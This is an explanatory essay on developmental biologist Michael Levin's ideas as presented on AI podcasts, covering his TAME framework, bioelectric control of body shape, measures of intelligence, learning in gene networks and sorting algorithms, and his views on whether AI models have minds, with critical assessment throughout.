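# Michael Levin on Machine Learning Street Talk and other AI podcasts

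## What ideas does Levin bring to AI audiences?

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University with degrees in computer science and biology. His laboratory studies morphogenesis, the process by which cells build and repair the shape of a body. He thinks that cells solve problems when they do this, and that their problem-solving, like that of at least some machines, differs from a brain's only in degree. AI podcasts invite him because of these views, and he explains them in terms their listeners know. In *Michael Levin*, an interview for the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), he compares today's molecular medicine to computing in the 1940s, when programming meant pulling cables in and out of the hardware. He would rather specify what cells should build and let them work out the details.

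The earliest AI show on Levin Lab's *Presentations*, his own dated list of interviews, is the machine-learning podcast TWIML, on 15 July 2019. The episode, *Inspiring New Machine Learning Platforms with Bioelectric Computation with Michael Levin* (2019), took up the theme of his earlier invited talk at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. He had suggested there that electrical signalling outside the nervous system might inspire new kinds of machine learning. The AI company GoodAI interviewed him in March 2022, and Lex Fridman did so that October. In February 2023 he appeared with the AI researcher Irina Rish on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Emergence, Intelligence, Transhumanism*, and that November he went on The Gradient with Adam Goldstein.

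Levin appeared on The Cognitive Revolution twice in 2024, in February and September. The host said that by the second visit, the first had become the show's most popular guest episode. Levin also returned to Street Talk alone, in an episode that came out in October 2024 (his own list dates it 9 September). In March 2025 he appeared on Artificiality, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, and on The Trajectory, in a series about posthuman intelligence. He also spoke to AI researchers at the AGI-25 conference in Iceland, returned to Fridman's podcast on 30 November 2025 for more than three hours, and gave a short interview to AI House Davos that December. His list, which runs to March 2026, shows no third Street Talk episode.

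### TAME

Levin calls his framework TAME, for Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere. In the paper of that name, Levin (2022) begins by denying that a sharp line separates real minds from mere mechanism. He argues from evolution that every creature with plans and memories descends from creatures with slightly simpler ones, and that at no point did a parent without a mind have a child with one. He also argues from engineering that because laboratories can already couple living brain cells to robots, a builder could make anything from 5% human cells and 95% robot to the reverse. Levin thinks no number of cells would be a good threshold for saying the whole thing has "true" cognition.

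Levin also discussed this question in his second Fridman interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, where he compared it to asking when somebody becomes an adult. Courts need a cutoff and have settled on 18, but nothing special happens on an eighteenth birthday, and car rental companies, which look at accident statistics, put the figure nearer 25. Fridman objected that if everything is a spectrum, it is hard to say anything concrete. Levin partly agreed, saying that it doesn't help to declare everything intelligent. He wants people to name particular capacities instead. For example, a system might habituate, meaning that it stops responding to a repeated stimulus, but be unable to associate one stimulus with another.

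The argument works well against a sharp line between things with minds and things without, but it gives less support to the idea that minds are everywhere. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain still isn't a heap, and some things could likewise have no mind at all. Levin partly allows for this. He writes that a thermos does not know whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because a theory of thermos cognition would predict nothing beyond what thermodynamics already predicts. But he also told Fridman that even particles may do something like pursuing goals, a guess that by his own rule needs an experiment.

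Levin treats a claim about a mind as a claim about tools. As he told Fridman, "cognitive claims are really protocol claims." To call a system intelligent is to propose working on it with certain methods, such as training or rewarding it, and others can then see how well those methods work. Levin uses "agency" to mean the degree to which a system pursues goals and finds new ways to reach them when something gets in the way. The right amount of agency to attribute to a system is the amount that lets people predict and control it most efficiently. What the system is made of doesn't settle this, nor does whether it evolved or was manufactured.

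A guess can be too high, as when someone tries to reason with a clock, or too low. Levin worries more about guessing too low, and the journal version of the paper, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, illustrates that mistake with a pigeon. Suppose you want the bird to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. You could train it, or you could try to read the picture out of its neurons, work out the answer yourself and then drive other neurons until it pecks the right button. Levin doesn't expect anyone to manage the second approach in our lifetimes. He suspects that biologists are doing the equivalent of controlling neurons in places where training would work. His example is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. When researchers gave models of these networks particular sequences of stimuli, the models showed several kinds of learning,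 including association. People usually assume that changing what such a network does requires changing its genes or their connections.

The framework allows researchers to try the tests of behavioural science on almost anything, but not to assume the results in advance. In July 2026 Levin told Thought Economics that he wants to dispel the assumption that these tests are only for "brainy things." When people suggest that the weather must have a mind too, he says he has no idea and that nobody has checked whether a hurricane habituates.

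These ideas owe a good deal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we should treat a thing as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour well. They also face the standard objection to Dennett's view, that being useful to treat as a mind seems different from being one. A critic can accept that training works on a gene network and still deny that the network knows anything. Levin thinks there is nothing further to deny. For him, a system that knows something differs from one that only "knows" it, in quotation marks, in how much the mental description helps. He also accepts the awkward consequence that the answer depends on the observer, since someone who understands the physics better may need less psychology. Experiments will probably not persuade readers who can't accept this, because they dispute what the results mean. Consciousness is mostly a separate subject.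 The TAME paper is about what systems can do, and Levin only sketches at the end what it might imply for experience.

### The spectrum of persuadability

If claims about minds are claims about tools, one can order systems by the tools that work best on them. Levin calls this ordering the spectrum of persuadability, and a figure in the TAME paper marks four points along it: a mechanical clock, a thermostat, a dog and a group of people arguing.

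To change what a clock does, you have to alter its parts, so you need to know how they work. A thermostat stores a target temperature and acts to bring the room to it. To change the room's temperature, you need to know that the thermostat has a target and how to set it, but not how the boiler works. With a dog, you don't set anything directly. You reward and punish, and the dog works out what to do. Levin likes to point out that people trained dogs and horses for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience. With a person, you can simply give a reason. The sentence carries very little information compared with the chemical changes it sets off in the listener's brain, and the speaker doesn't have to manage any of them.

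Knowledge of the mechanism matters less as one moves from machines toward people. Levin says the effort needed falls too, which seems more doubtful. Resetting a thermostat takes a second, while changing somebody's mind about politics can take years. The claim is better read as being about effort for a given result, since a few words can get a person to cross a continent and no adjustment could make a thermostat do that. He also says that influence starts to run both ways. Someone who argues with a person in good faith has to be open to being persuaded, which isn't required of someone adjusting a machine with a wrench.

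Levin is a bioengineer who wants to regrow limbs. He could try to control every molecular event in the process, send signals to the cells, or find what he calls "a very high-level prompt" that gets the tissue to build a limb on its own. He says most of his colleagues regard the last option as crazy, and he replies that nobody can know in advance where a tissue falls on this spectrum. That seems right, whether or not one calls the tissue a mind.

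### The cognitive light cone

Persuadability concerns how an outsider can influence a system. To compare systems by their goals, Levin uses the cognitive light cone, which is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. He took the name from physics, where a light cone puts space and time on the same diagram. The cone doesn't measure how far a system can sense. The James Webb telescope, for example, detects light from the edge of the visible universe but pursues no goals there.

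Levin gave Fridman rough estimates of how far different creatures' goals extend in space and time. A creature is probably a bacterium if its goals all concern the sugar within 10 or 20 microns of it, and it has perhaps twenty minutes of memory and five minutes of foresight. A dog may care about what happens within a few hundred yards, but it can't care about what will happen three weeks from now two towns over. Humans can worry about what will happen to financial markets long after they themselves are dead.

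Nobody has measured these numbers. They are illustrations, and they differ between versions of the paper. In the Levin preprint, the dog's limit is two weeks and the next town. The journal version uses a rat instead, with a limit of two months.

Fridman raised the good objection that one can read almost any goal into anything. Bacteria played a part in the history that led to human civilisation, so one could say that civilisation was their goal. Levin answered that you have to guess what the system is trying to reach, put a barrier in the way, and see what happens. If you stopped bacteria from evolving into anything more complex but kept them well fed, and they didn't look for a way around the barrier, then their goals were about food. He had already used the same method on simple sorting algorithms. He admits that the bacterial version is hopelessly impractical, but the general answer is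 sound. It means that a claim about a system's light cone is a hypothesis until somebody has tested it by blocking the goal.

Levin uses the concept mainly to explain the body. He argues that a single cell has tiny goals, such as keeping its acidity and metabolism within bounds, while cells in a network can pursue much bigger ones. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells rebuild the leg with the right number of digits and then stop, although no individual cell has any information about what a digit is.

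Cancer is Levin's example of the same process running backwards, and he used it in the 2024 Street Talk episode. Healthy cells exchange signals, many of them electrical, and the network as a whole stores a record of the organ they are maintaining. When a cell loses contact with its neighbours, it no longer takes part in the network's goal of maintaining the organ, and its light cone shrinks to the goals it can pursue alone. The rest of the body is now just its surroundings, and the cell behaves like an amoeba, eating, dividing and moving to wherever conditions are good.

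*Convergent Evolution*, the September 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, covers an experiment close to this story. Levin's colleague Leo Pio Lopez combined databases of genes, drugs and diseases into one network and used machine learning to predict missing links. One predicted link was between melanoma and GABA, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling. One GABA receptor is a channel that lets chloride through the cell membrane, changing the cell's voltage. When the team activated that channel with a drug, normal pigment cells multiplied, changed shape and burrowed into other tissues and blood vessels, much like a spreading melanoma but with no original tumour.

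That is decent evidence that disturbing cells' electrical signalling can set off cancer-like behaviour, but weaker evidence that the cells' goals have shrunk. A biologist with no interest in minds could say that the drug removed a signal that normally holds pigment cells in check, and would have expected the same outcome. By Levin's own standard, the light cone is justified if it leads somebody to a treatment they would have missed using the plainer description.

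### A goal stored in tissue

Levin argues that a tissue can have a goal, rather than merely tending to end up in the same place. His best example is a flatworm with two heads. Planarian flatworms can regrow a whole body from a small piece, and each piece normally grows one head and one tail.

The philosopher Wiktor Rorot describes the original procedure in *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026). The experimenters cut off the worms' tails and part of their bodies, then briefly put them in water containing octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the small channels through which neighbouring cells pass electrical signals. The worms then regrew in ordinary water. The experimenters also cut the nerve cords of some worms. Many worms grew a second head, in place of the tail or out of the side, and a few grew a third.

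More surprisingly, when researchers cut the two-headed worms again, the pieces went on producing two-headed worms in plain water, long after the blocker had left their tissues, according to the 2016 review *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*. Nobody had altered the worms' genes. A later experiment, which Levin describes in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, found what looks like the stored instruction. Researchers changed the voltage pattern in worms that still had one head, a normal body and normal gene activity, and these worms grew two heads when cut. The voltage pattern therefore determined what the worm would build if injured, rather than reflecting its current body. A different electrical treatment could return the pattern to normal.

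Levin considers this the strongest kind of evidence for a goal because his team found where the target was stored, read it and rewrote it, and the tissue then built to the new target. Flatworm fragments also reach a complete body from many different starting points and stop when they get there. Sceptics might compare this to a light switch, which stays where you put it but has no way of getting back there from another position. Similarly, when Levin's group scrambled the positions of tadpoles' eyes, nostrils and jaws, the organs mostly travelled by abnormal routes to their normal places in the frog's face.

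That is roughly what a thermostat does, with a body plan in place of a temperature, and Levin himself tentatively puts morphogenesis at the thermostat's level on his spectrum. The worm results don't justify putting it any higher. The experiments show how much control electrical signals have over body shape, but Rorot thinks that describing cells as agents that process information rests partly on the experiments and partly on stipulation.

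## How does he propose to measure intelligence?

Levin takes his working definition of intelligence from the psychologist William James, who described it as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. In James's example, two magnets separated by a piece of wood just press against it, because going around would mean first moving apart, but Romeo and Juliet, separated by a wall, find another way to meet. The definition doesn't mention brains, so a researcher can apply it to a cell or a computer program.

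To run a test, the researcher has to specify a space, a goal and an obstacle. The space needn't be physical. For a regenerating worm it could be the set of possible body shapes, and for a cell the set of possible patterns of gene activity. Without an obstacle, a system that can find new routes looks the same as a system with only one route. The result also depends on the observer, who has to guess the space and the goal and may not know the best way to prompt the system.

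Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an example from frog embryos. If you try to induce an eye with Pax6, the "master" gene for eyes, only tissue near the front of the embryo seems able to make one. With electrical signals, almost any tissue can, even gut or tail. The lab concludes that competency, its word for problem-solving ability, has no single correct value and reflects what some observer has managed to detect. That is a good reason to distrust negative results, but observers can also overestimate competency by choosing a space and a goal that make a system look clever.

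### Search efficiency

Levin's most general measure comes from a paper with Robert Chis-Ciure of the University of Sussex. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare what a system spends to reach a goal with what blind search would spend:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Both quantities measure the average time, energy or other resource used, and the blind searcher picks at random among the available moves. If blind search takes 10,000 steps and the system takes 100, the ratio is 100 and K is 2. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in efficiency. Scores for independent stages of a task can be added together.

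Calculating K requires first defining the problem in five parts: the possible states, the moves between them and the resources each uses, the moves that physics rules out, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system looks. An obstacle is an extra forbidden move. The comparison is fair only if the blind searcher's moves use the same resources and face the same restrictions as the system's.

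The paper works through two biological cases. An amoeba following a chemical trail covers about ten times its own length in 100 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that random movement would take nearly five hours to cover the same distance, based on measurements of how amoebas wander when there is no trail. That gives a K of about 2.2. A different textbook formula for random walks halves the estimated time, but K falls only to about 1.9.

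The second case is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which destroys most worms' heads within three days. By day 37, the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in the adapted heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these, out of about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 10²⁰ years to try them all. This gives a K of about 21.

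The amoeba's score is based on measured speeds, but the worm's depends heavily on the guess that ten genes had to change. With five genes and everything else the same, K would be about 9, a drop of twelve orders of magnitude. The calculation also assumes that the cells would have to try every combination, when many might work. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because they let the blind searcher start from the 2,700 transcripts, out of 138,000, that turned out to matter. That favours the blind searcher, but it doesn't make up for not knowing how many genes had to change. They acknowledge that K is only as good as its model of blind search, and they think one of its virtues is that it forces people to state such assumptions.

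I think there is a deeper problem, which a bowling ball illustrates.

Suppose a ball rolls 100 metres down a slope in 10 seconds. A ball that moved a metre in a random direction ten times a second would need roughly 10,000 moves, or 1,000 seconds, to get as far. The rolling ball therefore has a K of 2, about the same as the amoeba. If gravity is treated as a restriction that the blind searcher must face too, the ball scores 0, but then there needs to be a reason to count the amoeba's chemistry as its skill and not as another restriction.

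Levin Lab credits bowling balls with "nano-goals", since an engineer can rely on them to get down a hill unaided, but it considers these goals incredibly minimal. James's definition handles this case better than K does, because a ball stops if you put a wall across the slope. The amoeba calculation includes no wall, so it measures how fast the cell reaches its target, not whether it could find another way there.

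The makers of AI benchmarks set the tasks and define success, so the observer has less to decide. But an AI model's score can still change a lot depending on the prompts and tools that testers give it, as Levin would expect.

### Learning in gene networks

Levin's group has also tested whether models of gene regulatory networks can learn, and he discussed this work on Machine Learning Street Talk in 2024. *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (Biswas, Clawson and Levin, 2022) defines trainability as the ability to change future behaviour based on past experience.

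The test copies Pavlov's experiment with dogs. The researchers choose three genes in the model to stand in for the food, the bell and the dog's salivation. At first, stimulating the "food" gene activates the "salivation" gene, but stimulating the "bell" gene doesn't. The researchers then stimulate both together. If stimulating the "bell" gene alone now activates the "salivation" gene, they count the network as having learned an association.

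Levin and the roboticist Joshua Bongard explain in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) that the program tried every possible choice of three genes in each network. It found many cases of learning in biological networks and far fewer in random ones. The random networks are an essential control because even a 20-gene network offers 6,840 ways to assign the three roles, and some might pass by luck. Bongard and Levin suggest that evolution favours networks that can learn. It could also favour something else, such as stability, that happens to produce memory.

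The same network often showed several kinds of memory, depending on which genes the researchers stimulated and which they measured. This is an example of what Levin calls polycomputing, in which one physical process can carry out several computations at once, depending on who is observing or using it.

In 2025 Federico Pigozzi, Adam Goldstein and Levin added a measure of causal emergence, which is roughly how far a network behaves as a whole rather than as separate parts. They found that conditioning tended to increase it. The measure is useful because it doesn't depend on which response gene the experimenter picked. According to Levin Lab's publication list, the group extended the search for learning to models of ecosystems in 2026.

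These results come from models, and a living cell may not learn just because a model of it does. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues that gives some reason for caution. It found that the evidence for associative learning in whole single-celled organisms, including bacteria, *Paramecium* and slime moulds, had clear limitations and had partly failed to replicate. The model results also don't yet show intelligence in James's sense, because nobody has put an obstacle between the network and a goal.

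### The sorting experiment

The sorting experiment does include obstacles. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) chose sorting programs because they are only a few lines long, with no room for an undiscovered mechanism. Normally one central program moves all the numbers in a list. They instead gave each of 100 numbers its own copy of a sorting rule, as if it were a cell finding its place in a body.

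They used three rules. Under bubble sort, an element swaps with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Under insertion sort, it swaps only with its left neighbour, and only once everything further left is in order. Under selection sort, its target starts as the leftmost position. It swaps with the element there if its own number is smaller, and otherwise its target moves one place right. All three versions sorted the list.

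The researchers then froze some elements. Some couldn't start a swap but could still be moved by others, and the rest couldn't move at all. With three movable frozen elements, bubble sort left an average of 2.6 elements out of order and selection sort left 13.2. With three immovable ones the ranking reversed, with 5.4 errors for bubble sort and 2.9 for selection sort. The distributed versions were more robust than the central programs, making fewer errors in every case.

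Levin puts more emphasis on what he calls delayed gratification. Lists sometimes became less sorted before becoming more sorted, although the code has no step that checks progress. Zhang and colleagues scored this by subtracting the loss of order from the gain that followed, then dividing by the loss. If a list loses 4 points of order and then gains 5, it scores 0.25. Because random movement also produces dips, they checked whether the score rose when there were more obstacles. As the number of frozen elements went from zero to three, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.10 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend.

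Levin and his coauthors conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they encounter defects. The score doesn't quite show that, because it can rise when recoveries get bigger, even if dips don't become more common.

Whether a list backtracks also depends on how one measures order. The researchers counted how many elements were larger than the one to their left. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, that count is two. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and lowers the count to one, so the list seems to have gone backwards. But one can also count all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, and that number has fallen from three to two. Every swap under the bubble and insertion rules lowers this second count by exactly one, with or without frozen elements, so by this measure these lists never backtrack. A random list of 100 numbers has 2,475 such pairs on average,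 and the distributed versions needed about 2,449 and 2,483 swaps.

Levin can say that intelligence was always relative to an observer's choice of space. That is consistent, but he still needs a reason to prefer the measure on which the lists look patient. By his own standard, that measure would have to help someone predict or control the sorting better.

### Why do the elements cluster?

The experiment's most famous result came from lists in which each element was randomly assigned one of two sorting rules, which the researchers call algotypes. No element can detect its own algotype or its neighbour's. At the start, about half the elements sat next to one with the same algotype. That share rose during sorting and fell back to half at the end, when the numbers had to be in order.

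Any fluctuating quantity has a peak, so a rise above half isn't enough to show clustering. As a control, the researchers ran lists in which the two "types" followed identical rules. The right-hand column below gives the peaks when they allowed each number to appear ten times, so that elements of the same type could stay together without breaking the final order.

| Rules mixed | Peak with identical rules | Peak with different rules | Peak with repeated numbers |
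|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The clustering is real but modest, at 4 to 12 percentage points above the control. On the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin said that elements cluster even more when numbers can repeat. The peaks don't support that, since two of the three fell slightly with repeats. Instead, clusters involving selection sort now lasted to the end.

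The different speeds of the rules could explain most of this. A list using only selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps, less than half as many as the other two. Fast elements would reach their places early and bunch together, and slower ones would later arrive and split them up. Zhang and colleagues proposed this and accepted that it "can be the explanation" after seeing the results with repeated numbers. It fits the table well, because bubble and insertion sort need almost the same number of swaps and cluster least. The little clustering they show could come from timing, since an insertion element has to wait for the list to its left while a bubble element can move at once. A good test would give every element the same rule and make half of them slower.

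In the podcast, Levin and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms preferred another explanation, that elements behave as if they were reducing uncertainty, because a neighbour of the same type is more predictable. Levin agreed that the code makes no predictions. The speed explanation requires fewer assumptions and also accounts for which mixtures cluster most, so by Levin's own standard it is currently the better one.

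In a 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once every element acts on its own, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm, and that everyone already knew simple local rules can produce surprising patterns. The first point has some merit, since the distributed selection sort needed 11 times as many swaps as the ordinary one and is hardly the same program. But it doesn't apply to the ordinary central programs, which also showed the dips and recoveries.

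The mixed lists at least suggest an experiment on animals. If researchers combined stem cells from two flatworm species with different head shapes, Zhang and colleagues would expect patches of tissue from each species, even without special molecules that make like cells stick together. This prediction is more valuable than the argument over what to call the clustering, because an experiment could prove it wrong.

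### Is it a category error?

Many critics say that words like "learning" and "goal" don't apply to gene networks or lists. Levin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people talk as if a higher authority had set these categories, and that "the categories should change with the science." Levin Lab compares the objection to the old belief that objects on Earth and objects in the sky obey different laws.

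The comparison fairly shows that nobody can settle the matter by definition. But physicists justified using one set of laws by predicting the motions of planets, and Levin has to justify his vocabulary separately in each case. His case is stronger for gene networks than for sorting, because thinking about training led gene network researchers to try stimuli they might not otherwise have tried.

The philosopher Fred Adams argues more specifically that real cognition needs representations, which are about something, present it in a particular way, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond with the example of the flatworm that has one head but stores a voltage pattern for two. The pattern describes a body the worm doesn't have, and tissues can misread such patterns and build the wrong thing. This partly meets Adams's conditions, though a thermostat's setting also describes a temperature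 the room doesn't have. The example doesn't show that the worm represents its future body in one particular way rather than another, as Adams also requires.

Another philosopher, Carrie Figdor, objects that biologists can't attribute a mental function found in one lineage to another while ignoring how it evolved and what performs it. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that K ties each claim to measurable resource use and physical limits. That helps with the amoeba, but the worm's score depends too heavily on the guess about ten genes to be compared with another animal's.

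Part of the trouble is that Levin's technical terms claim much less than the same words do in ordinary use. In the sorting paper, a "goal" is only a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite challenges. Listeners can easily forget this, and Levin doesn't always help. He told Solms that the elements cluster with "their own kin" and that finding this felt like uncovering hidden motivations. Solms then wondered whether the same principle explains human prejudice and said the thought sent a chill down his spine, but a difference in sorting speed would give no reason to think that it does.

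## Does he think neural networks and language models have minds?

Levin thinks a machine could have a mind, and that today's AI models probably show at least primitive kinds of cognition. He doesn't claim to know how much cognition they have, and he doubts people can find out by talking to the models. In GoodAI's *A Conversation with Michael Levin* (2022), he said that he didn't believe in "a privileged substrate for intelligence" and that engineers would someday be able to reproduce whatever living things do.

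The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that organisms and machines differ fundamentally. In Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), he argued that people couldn't seamlessly replace themselves with machine parts over time. If he is right, Levin's imagined series of hybrids, from mostly human to mostly robot, is not continuous. Levin points out that living cells on a grid of electrodes can play the video game Pong. That shows cells and machines can work together, but not that a machine could take over everything a cell does.

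Levin agrees that engineers build AI very differently from how evolution builds animals. For years he has advised machine-learning researchers to copy more of biology than just the brain.

### What do standard neural networks lack?

The difference Levin stresses most is that a body has parts with their own goals at every level. In *At the intersection of AI & developmental biology*, he gives the example of a salamander's kidney tubule, a tiny tube that is normally eight to ten cells around. When researchers made the cells larger, fewer joined to form the tube, and when the cells were gigantic, a single one bent around itself to form it. The cells reached the same result by a different molecular mechanism, which fits William James's definition of intelligence.

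The units of a standard neural network just combine numbers and pass on the result. Levin told GoodAI, a Prague laboratory that works on general AI, that engineers usually build with "dumb parts" and get one level of agency, or two at best. He advised making every level a goal-directed agent. He said each level should reward the one below for useful work without managing the details, and the lowest units should have to compete to survive.

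The hard part is credit assignment, or working out which parts of a system deserve credit for a good result. GoodAI's Jan Feyereisl said his team was struggling with it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2025, Levin described a biological mechanism that might help. A cell in the wrong place leaks stress molecules, and its neighbours, which can't distinguish these molecules from their own, become more ready to change. Once they let the cell through, stress falls in all the cells, so the neighbours' help doesn't depend on altruism. Levin also said his group was working with a company called Softmax on enlarging the goals that artificial systems can pursue.

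Ordinary networks handle credit assignment with backpropagation, a training method that calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. Giving the parts their own goals would make this harder and riskier. In *Beyond the brain*, Levin says that robots don't get cancer because few have parts with their own agendas that could break away from the whole. In return for that risk, a body copes very well with damage and surprises. The biology makes this trade-off plausible, but standard networks have become far more capable since 2022 without following Levin's advice, so fluent language and programming don't seem to require it.

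Levin also thinks that animals use memory differently from computers. A caterpillar's brain largely dissolves during metamorphosis, yet moths and butterflies show signs of remembering what the caterpillar learned. Detailed instructions for crawling would be useless to an animal with wings. If the caterpillar had learned that a certain smell means danger, the butterfly could keep that link but would have to work out a new response. On this view, a memory is more like a message that a later self has to interpret, whereas a computer is supposed to return exactly the data it stored.

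This gives memory the shape of a bow tie. Many experiences go in on one side, a narrow code in the middle keeps the gist, and the animal expands that code into behaviour that suits its present body. Machine learning has bow ties too, such as the autoencoder, a network that squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. But an autoencoder rebuilds every picture with the same trained network, while the butterfly has to use a new brain. Some AI agents are now a little closer to the butterfly's situation, because they summarise their work when a task gets too long for their memory and then carry on from the summary.

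Polycomputing is harder to count as a difference. Levin asked Feyereisl to imagine a squishy alien object that puts out signals. One person sees only physics and chemistry, while another finds that it plays alien chess if its signals are interpreted the right way. Levin doesn't think there is an objective answer to whether the object follows an algorithm. But the same would then be true of a computer chip, so neural networks can't lack polycomputing altogether. At most, bodies may make more use of it, for instance if one tissue treats a voltage as a signal to grow while another treats it as a signal to move.

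Levin's emphasis has shifted over the years. His 2019 interview on TWIML AI covered new AI architectures and the way brains adapt to changed bodies, and in 2022 he gave GoodAI something close to a design. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Why Intelligence Isn't Limited To Brains* (2024), he talked about gene networks that learn and cognitive light cones, ideas that are more useful for recognising minds than for building them.

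### Does a mind need a body?

Some researchers think AI has no real understanding of the world because it has never experienced it. Akila Kadambi, quoted by the USC Chan Division of Occupational Science and Occupational Therapy, sees a sign of this in how AI systems interpret a cluster of moving dots that traces a person walking. People recognise the walker easily, but AI systems have mistaken the dots for constellations.

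Levin thinks this relies on too narrow an idea of a body. Life was solving problems in other spaces long before any animal had muscles. A cell can "move" by switching genes on and off, and it senses the results in its own chemistry. For Levin, a body is any loop of sensing and acting in some space, so lacking a robot body doesn't rule out a mind. Kadambi's dots reveal a weakness in three-dimensional space, but a system with that weakness could still be competent in other spaces. A chatbot that answers one question does very little sensing and acting, while an agent that runs commands and reads the results does much more.

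*Glamour muscles* (2023) agrees that embodiment doesn't depend on moving through space, but defines it more strictly, as constantly negotiating the function, design and integrity of one's own body. It also emphasizes an organism's active resistance to annihilation. A program that can't move might therefore be more embodied than a walking robot. Current language models probably wouldn't qualify, because engineers keep them running, so the models don't have to maintain themselves. Levin's looser definition includes more systems, so calling a system embodied tells you less about it.

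Bodies might still be important for learning. Levin discussed this in a session with Tarin Ziyaee and the roboticist Joshua Bongard, which Levin Lab dates to 23 September 2025. *Embodied Natural Intelligence VS Embodied AI* starts from the fact that animals treat tools as extensions of their bodies, including tools with no precedent in their evolution. A monkey can drive a car, for example. Robots in 2025 were brittle by comparison, despite having an internet's worth of data to learn from.

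Levin's tadpoles show the same flexibility. His lab raised some with an eye on the tail and none in the head. The eye's nerve sometimes reached only the spinal cord, but the animals could still learn visual tasks. This is good evidence that animals have a very general ability to learn what their bodies can do, but it doesn't show that only a body can provide that ability. Language models may get some of it second-hand, from text that people with bodies wrote. Levin has discussed this kind of transfer with the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, comparing it with memories that pass from caterpillar to butterfly.

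### Are a model's words good evidence?

Levin made his clearest statement about language models in the November 2025 Fridman interview, where he said that watching the models' language "may be a total red herring" because people force them to produce it. He would rather ask what else the models are doing that nobody has noticed.

Levin bases his argument on the sorting experiment, in which elements clustered by algotype although the code specified only sorting. He calls the clustering an intrinsic motivation, meaning one that the algorithm neither prescribes nor forbids. He would be very surprised if bubble sort and living things both had such motivations and nothing in between did, so he expects language models to have them too. He also calls these motivations "side quests", after the optional tasks in video games. He says that if you make a child sit in maths class all day, you will never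 learn what else the child might be interested in.

Levin's position is that a model's remarks about its own aims may be poor evidence of what it pursues, because its side quests may have nothing to do with language. He says he doesn't know whether the two are connected. In animals, evolution ties what a creature can do to what it was selected for, and something similar might happen in complex AI systems. He says that when he suspects there is more going on in these models, it isn't because they claim to have an inner perspective.

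That caution is sensible even without the sorting experiment, because a model that learned from human writing would probably talk about feelings whether or not it had any. The inference from sorting algorithms to language models is much weaker. Levin's group had looked at only about five other systems, which he called "a small N", and differences in speed could explain most of the clustering. His definition of motivation is also too broad. It would count a laptop getting warm while running bubble sort as motivated behavior, because the program neither prescribes nor forbids the warmth.

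Levin would reply that a behavioural scientist would recognise clustering, unlike heat, as a kind of behaviour. But his own method of checking is to put an obstacle in front of the supposed goal. The need to put the numbers in order was one such obstacle, and when no numbers were repeated, the clusters disappeared.

Language may be a red herring when we look for what else a model does, but it can still help us judge how well the model reasons. In *Beyond the brain*, Levin suggests that language may be another space in which living things solve problems. If so, a model that can reach the same answer by several routes would show intelligence in his sense, even if people forced it to learn the language.

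The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello also thinks that fluent talk proves little, but he has a stricter account of agency. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *What It Would Actually Take for a Machine to Have Agency* (19 November 2026), he argued that agency begins with unpredictability. The right behaviour can be built into an organism if its environment is predictable, but otherwise the organism has to be able to make decisions.

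Tomasello distinguishes several levels of agency in animals. Reptiles run simple control loops. A squirrel can imagine itself falling and take another branch, and a great ape will look for more information before it commits. Humans can also form joint goals and attend to things together. When children lose the sound on a video call, they invent gestures and turn them into conventions. Tomasello thinks language grew out of abilities like these, and that language models started with language without developing those abilities first.

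Levin puts everything on one continuum and would place a thermostat low on it, while Tomasello thinks a thermostat lacks something essential. Tomasello's levels have the advantage of naming abilities that can be tested. Experimenters could hide a fact that an AI agent needs and see whether it investigates before acting, or give two agents a channel without words and see whether they develop a code.

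Levin made his podcast remarks about language models before the AI agents of 2026, which can work on their own for long periods. He spoke to GoodAI months before ChatGPT came out. When models only produced text, their words were most of what anyone could observe. An agent also tries things, runs into errors, and either gives up or finds another way. Levin's advice to look past the language is therefore much easier to follow now, and researchers can run his obstacle test on the models directly.

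### The Platonic space hypothesis

Levin asks where a behaviour comes from if nobody programmed it and evolution didn't select for it. His answer, the most controversial part of his work, begins with mathematics.

Nobody can arrange 23 tiles into a complete rectangle more than one tile wide, whatever the tiles are made of, because 23 is a prime number. Platonists hold that such mathematical facts exist independently of the physical world. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) proposes that some patterns on the same spectrum as these facts are kinds of minds. He thinks a mind is related to its body as a mathematical fact is related to the physical things it affects. He thinks machines, too, express these patterns to varying degrees.

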